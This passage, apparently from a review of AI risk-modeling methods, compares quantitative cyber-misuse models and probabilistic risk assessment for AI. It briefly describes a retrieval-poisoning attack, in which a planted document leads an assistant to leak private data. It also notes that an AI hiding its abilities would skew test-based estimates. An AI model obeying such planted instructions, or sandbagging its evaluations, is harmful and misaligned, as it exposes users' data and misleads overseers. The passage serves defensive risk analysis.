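Developers could make their threat modeling more rigorous without adopting STPA by writing out every stage of a threat scenario, linking each stage to a test result, and estimating how likely an attacker is to get through all of them. Touzet and colleagues call this risk modeling. It combines scenario building, in which analysts map the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, with risk estimation, in which they judge how likely and how severe the harm is. Touzet and colleagues argue that decision-makers need both, because without an estimate of a danger's size they can't weigh it against the cost of reducing it.

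They count STPA among the tools for building scenarios, alongside fault trees and event trees. Two detailed proposals for AI do without it.

### From a scenario to a yearly loss

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step procedure. The steps are easiest to follow in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which applies them to criminals and spies who use AI in cyberattacks.

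To choose scenarios, the analysts combine lists of attackers, targets and types of attack, then discard any combinations that are unrealistic, rare or unlikely to change much with AI. In cybersecurity, the lists can give 560 combinations, of which nine remained.

In the second step, they divide each scenario into four factors and multiply them: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Suppose 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, one attempt in 20 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $200,000:

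50 × 20 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $10 million a year

Now suppose AI attracts ten more groups, lets each make 25 attempts, and raises the success rate to 6 percent and the damage to $220,000:

60 × 25 × 0.06 × $220,000 = $19.8 million a year

In this invented example, no factor rose by more than a quarter, but the loss almost doubled. A developer that tested only for one dramatic capability could miss an increase like this.

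The analysts then split the probability of success into stages, much as a fault-tree analyst would. They take the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of 14 things attackers try to achieve, such as getting into a network or moving from machine to machine. They include only stages the attack can't succeed without, and estimate each one on the assumption that the stage before it succeeded. If attackers could complete a stage in several ways, the analysts join these with OR. They use another link, CHOICE, when attackers can try only one of the ways. For example, a gang might smuggle data out through disguised internet traffic or on an insider's USB stick, but trying both would increase its risk of exposure.

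The third step is to estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI, using crime statistics, case studies and an expert's review. To test this review, Murray and colleagues sent one expert 12 probabilities, three of them deliberately false, and the expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging but comes from only one expert.

Next, the analysts choose AI capability tests relevant to each factor. The cyber study used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from schemes that pay people to find them.

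In the fifth step, experts connect the tests to the factors. The analysts pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty from each test. For each task, they ask the experts what a factor's value would be if attackers had an AI that could solve that task but nothing harder. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts answer alone, discuss their disagreements, then answer again. For one ransomware scenario with ten factors, each expert had to provide 50 such answers.

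Finally, a computer turns each answer into a curve showing how likely each value is. It then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and calculates the loss. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible yearly losses. The analysts arrange the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which factors influence which others. When a new AI model comes out, they can enter its test scores and recalculate the risk without consulting the experts again.

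### What the cyber models found

Murray and colleagues grade attackers from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the most capable states). The last column of the table compares the expected yearly damage if there were no useful AI with the expected yearly damage if attackers had the best AI of October 2025.

| Attackers | Target | Attack | Change in expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Wealthy or data-rich organizations | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Up, by the most |
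| OC2 | The same | Data theft with bought passwords | Up |
| OC2 | The same | Stealing passwords to sell | Up |
| OC3 | The same | Flooding a service with traffic | Up |
| OC3 | Small companies | Ransomware | Up |
| OC3 | Large companies | Ransomware | Down |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Up |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Up |
| OC5 | Government and defense | Espionage | Down |

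The estimates were even higher for an AI that could solve every task in both tests. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios, so AI seemed to help attackers carry out more attacks and better ones.

Nine human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented security experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible ones. On the ransomware scenario, which the language model also estimated, its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. When the factors were multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the language model's.

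The two decreases in the table also come from the language model. Its rationale was that AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But it also tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates, which can lower the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities with no natural upper limit, Murray and colleagues calculate the average of a curve as (a + 4m + b) / 6, where *a* and *b* are its ends and *m* is its peak. If the damage from an attack is most likely $200,000 but could be anywhere from $100,000 to $900,000, the average is $300,000. If the upper end falls to $400,000, the average drops to about $217,000. So the risk model could show AI reducing the damage only because the language model's range left out the worst cases.

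The largest increase, for amateur phishing, is also weakly supported, because neither test measures how well an AI can deceive people. The language model had to estimate this from an AI's skill at solving hacking puzzles and exploiting software flaws.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They see more value in comparing risks and in publishing figures so that experts can find exactly where they disagree.

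### Starting from the AI system

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader but less precise method, adapted from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors work through a list of aspects of an AI system, grouped into its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its affordances (such as internet access), and the parts of society or nature it could affect.

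For each aspect, the assessors hold everything else fixed, imagine the aspect at the highest level the system could plausibly reach, and ask what new harms would become possible. They look for harms from competence, where the AI succeeds at something people don't want, and harms from incompetence, where it fails at something people do want. The most dangerous systems may combine the two. For example, an AI that is good at planning but poor at foreseeing side effects could carry out a harmful plan very efficiently.

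The assessors then trace a path from the aspect to a harm. In one example, an AI assistant can add outside documents to its reference library. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant stores it. When the assistant later retrieves the document while answering a routine question, it follows the instructions and sends private data to an outsider. Assessors can also start with the harm and work backward, as threat modelers do. They might begin with mass manipulation and conclude that it requires an AI with sophisticated reasoning and detailed knowledge of human behavior.

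The assessors choose from broad bands of likelihood instead of exact probabilities, and from six levels of severity, the highest of which is a global catastrophe. A spreadsheet combines their ratings into a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth because they would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Murray and colleagues call the approach systematic but warn that it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. The spreadsheet was still in early user testing when the paper came out, so there is less evidence about how the method performs in practice.

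### Controllers, coverage and traceability

Both methods are more systematic than a list of threat scenarios. Like STPA, they can be judged on whether analysts model controllers and feedback, whether anyone can check the coverage, and whether a reader can trace the steps.

| | Controllers and feedback | Coverage | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault or event tree | No | Within the tree | Yes, if analysts record the safeguard for each event |
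| Murray and colleagues | No | Within a catalog of 14 stages | From damage to test results, but not to safeguards |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Feedback only, as an optional extra | Across a list of aspects | Yes, through a log |

The fault tree for the AI-assisted blackout can be made fully traceable and checked for missing safeguards without a control structure. If the company recorded a safeguard, a test and a responsible person for each event, a reader could trace the outage to the filters on the hosted model and back again. A computer could also list every minimal combination of events that is enough to cause the outage. There are two, one through the hosted model and one through stolen weights, and the company could check that each has a safeguard. Similarly, an event tree with five barriers that can each work or fail has at most 2⁵ = 32 branches, and an analyst can check that none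 is blank.

These completeness checks cover only what somebody put in the tree. Analysts can also draw a tree without asking who suspends an attacker's account or how that person learns about the attack.

Murray and colleagues leave control out of their models almost entirely. They don't include defenders' reactions to AI-assisted attacks, and they assume attackers have full access to an AI's dangerous capabilities. They suggest analysts could account for safeguards by multiplying the risk by the probability that an attacker gets around them. But that single probability would have to cover the filters, the monitoring, the reviewers and the power to suspend accounts. If the queue of alerts grew, the probability would change, but the model wouldn't include the cause.

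A Bayesian network also can't represent feedback as a loop, because its arrows can never lead back to where they started. For example, slow suspensions let attackers keep using their accounts, which produces more alerts, and the extra alerts slow suspensions further. Jackson and colleagues say analysts could represent such changes by giving the network separate factors for each period, but that this would greatly increase the number of estimates. A model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might depend on each other. With a separate copy of each factor for every month of a year, it would have 120 factors and 7,140 pairs.

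For each scenario, Murray and colleagues go through the 14 stages in the MITRE catalog and decide which belong, so a reviewer can see if they skipped one. They may still overlook a route within a stage. Analysts can allow for this with a "leak", a probability that the event happens in some way the diagram doesn't show. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they may not have included every route.

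A missing route can change the answer a great deal. In the blackout tree, the attackers got the AI's help with probability 0.118, either by defeating the safeguards or by using stolen weights. Suppose late suspensions gave them a third, independent route that worked a quarter of the time:

1 − (0.9 × 0.98 × 0.75) = 0.3385

The probability of an outage would be 0.3385 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0034, almost three times the original estimate. An STPA team that found the late suspension would have improved the estimate, even though STPA doesn't produce probabilities.

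Adding detail can make this problem worse. Experts who estimate whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on everything they know, including methods that nobody has listed. If they instead estimate five named methods separately, they leave out any method not on the list. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting a stage when they think the split would add more error than it removes.

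These risk models also favor scenarios that have been common in the past. The justification is that new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is reasonable for ransomware, but much less so for catastrophes, which are almost all new.

Wisakanto and colleagues' method is closer to STPA's table of unsafe control actions, because assessors go through the aspects one by one and would notice a blank. Three of the four groups of aspects describe the AI system, so assessors can compare them with the actual system. The fourth covers effects on the world, which assessors cannot check in this way. Wisakanto and colleagues say that nobody could list every way AI might cause harm, and they offer the most specific entries in their list only as examples.

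The method does best on traceability. For each path to harm, assessors record where it starts, the main steps, the evidence, the assumptions and how much the result would change if an assumption were wrong. They also record the system's safeguards. In the cyber models, a reader can trace an estimate of damage to a factor, then to a test and an expert's reasons, and so can see that the phishing estimate rests on tests unrelated to phishing. But these models leave out the safeguards, so a reader can trace an estimate only as far as the AI's capabilities.

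### The dispute over numbers

Carlucci and colleagues considered quantitative risk modeling for their study of loss of control but rejected it. They argue that there is no accepted way to divide the path to a catastrophe into steps, that there have been no such catastrophes from which to estimate a rate, and that tests of what AI models tend to do are too immature to use as inputs. Cybersecurity, by contrast, has a standard catalog of attack steps and decades of data about real attackers. The group does not oppose quantifying risk in general, and one member, Jakub Kryś, also worked on the cyber models.

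Analysts can learn only a little from the absence of past catastrophes. If catastrophes happen independently and at a steady rate, three years without one rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about one a year. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 years with the same confidence would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Analysts have to use judgment to estimate rates between those two figures.

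Advocates of quantification reply that people have to make decisions anyway. A company might be able to afford more reviewers or better security for its model weights, but not both. STPA can show that both protect against a loss, but not which would prevent more harm. Anyone who chooses between them is making an estimate, and writing it down lets other people criticize it.

Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions can turn out to be wrong, which helps analysts improve. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and recorded damage barely changes, the analysts know they should review the model. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage is much harder to refute. One of their ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, each gang will carry out many more attacks that both encrypt and steal the victim's data. They expect the increase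 to be large enough for security companies to notice.

This is a good argument for modeling ransomware, because attacks are frequent and analysts can soon compare their predictions with events. But it is a weak argument for modeling loss of control, because a catastrophe might be the first clear evidence that an estimate was too low.

Murray and colleagues believe their method would also work for loss of control, since such a scenario has an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues point out that no equivalent of the MITRE catalog exists for loss of control, or for chemical and biological weapons. The lack of a catalog supports Carlucci and colleagues' first objection and extends it to dangers that developers already treat as their most important threat models.

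The estimates also depend on test scores, which is a particular problem for loss of control because an AI that hid its abilities would lower every estimate based on those scores. Murray and colleagues say the probability of such an error could outweigh every other number in a model. Using a language model in place of human experts adds to the difficulty. Jackson and colleagues call this "epistemic circularity", because the estimator is the same kind of system as the one being assessed.

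The evidence favors Carlucci and colleagues' view of loss of control, at least for numbers precise enough to compare with a fixed limit. Two groups of estimators could differ more than tenfold about ransomware, which is far better understood than loss of control. Rough estimates may still help a company decide what to work on first. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can give different estimates of total damage and still show that the same safeguard would prevent the most.

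Touzet and colleagues suggest another way to limit the role of numbers. They found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probabilities with deterministic requirements, which rule out certain events instead of limiting how often they may happen. An STPA constraint such as "the service must not help a user attack a grid" has this form. But writing a constraint doesn't guarantee that an AI model will satisfy it. Developers train these models instead of designing them part by part, so they can't yet prove much about how one will behave. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety people can verify.

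### What an expert workshop left open

Jackson and colleagues' paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. The field has not agreed on which kind of diagram suits which danger, or on how many scenarios are enough. Because any set of scenarios covers only part of the risk, participants thought that many current estimates may be lower bounds. A company can use a lower bound to help compare safeguards, but not to show that a model is safe to release.

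Many participants also doubted that more complicated models were worth building with so little data. They expected the field to need several models with different assumptions, as in weather forecasting. People can be more confident in results that the models share, and analysts can use the differences to learn which assumptions matter most. This would also let developers use STPA alongside a probabilistic model without merging them.

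Participants favored sharing the general findings of risk models widely and the details only with trusted technical bodies. They thought the structure of a model would often be more useful to others than its numbers, and less sensitive. They also wanted analysts to record the assumptions behind each number and to update a model when an assumption fails, for example after the release of a much more capable AI.

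The hardest problem is validation. Flood modelers can compare their predictions with records of past floods, but analysts of AI catastrophes have no such records. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking the models one piece at a time. In an uplift study, for example, researchers give novice hackers an AI model and measure how much it helps them with a particular task. Comparing the result with the human experts' and the language model's estimates for that stage would show which was closer.
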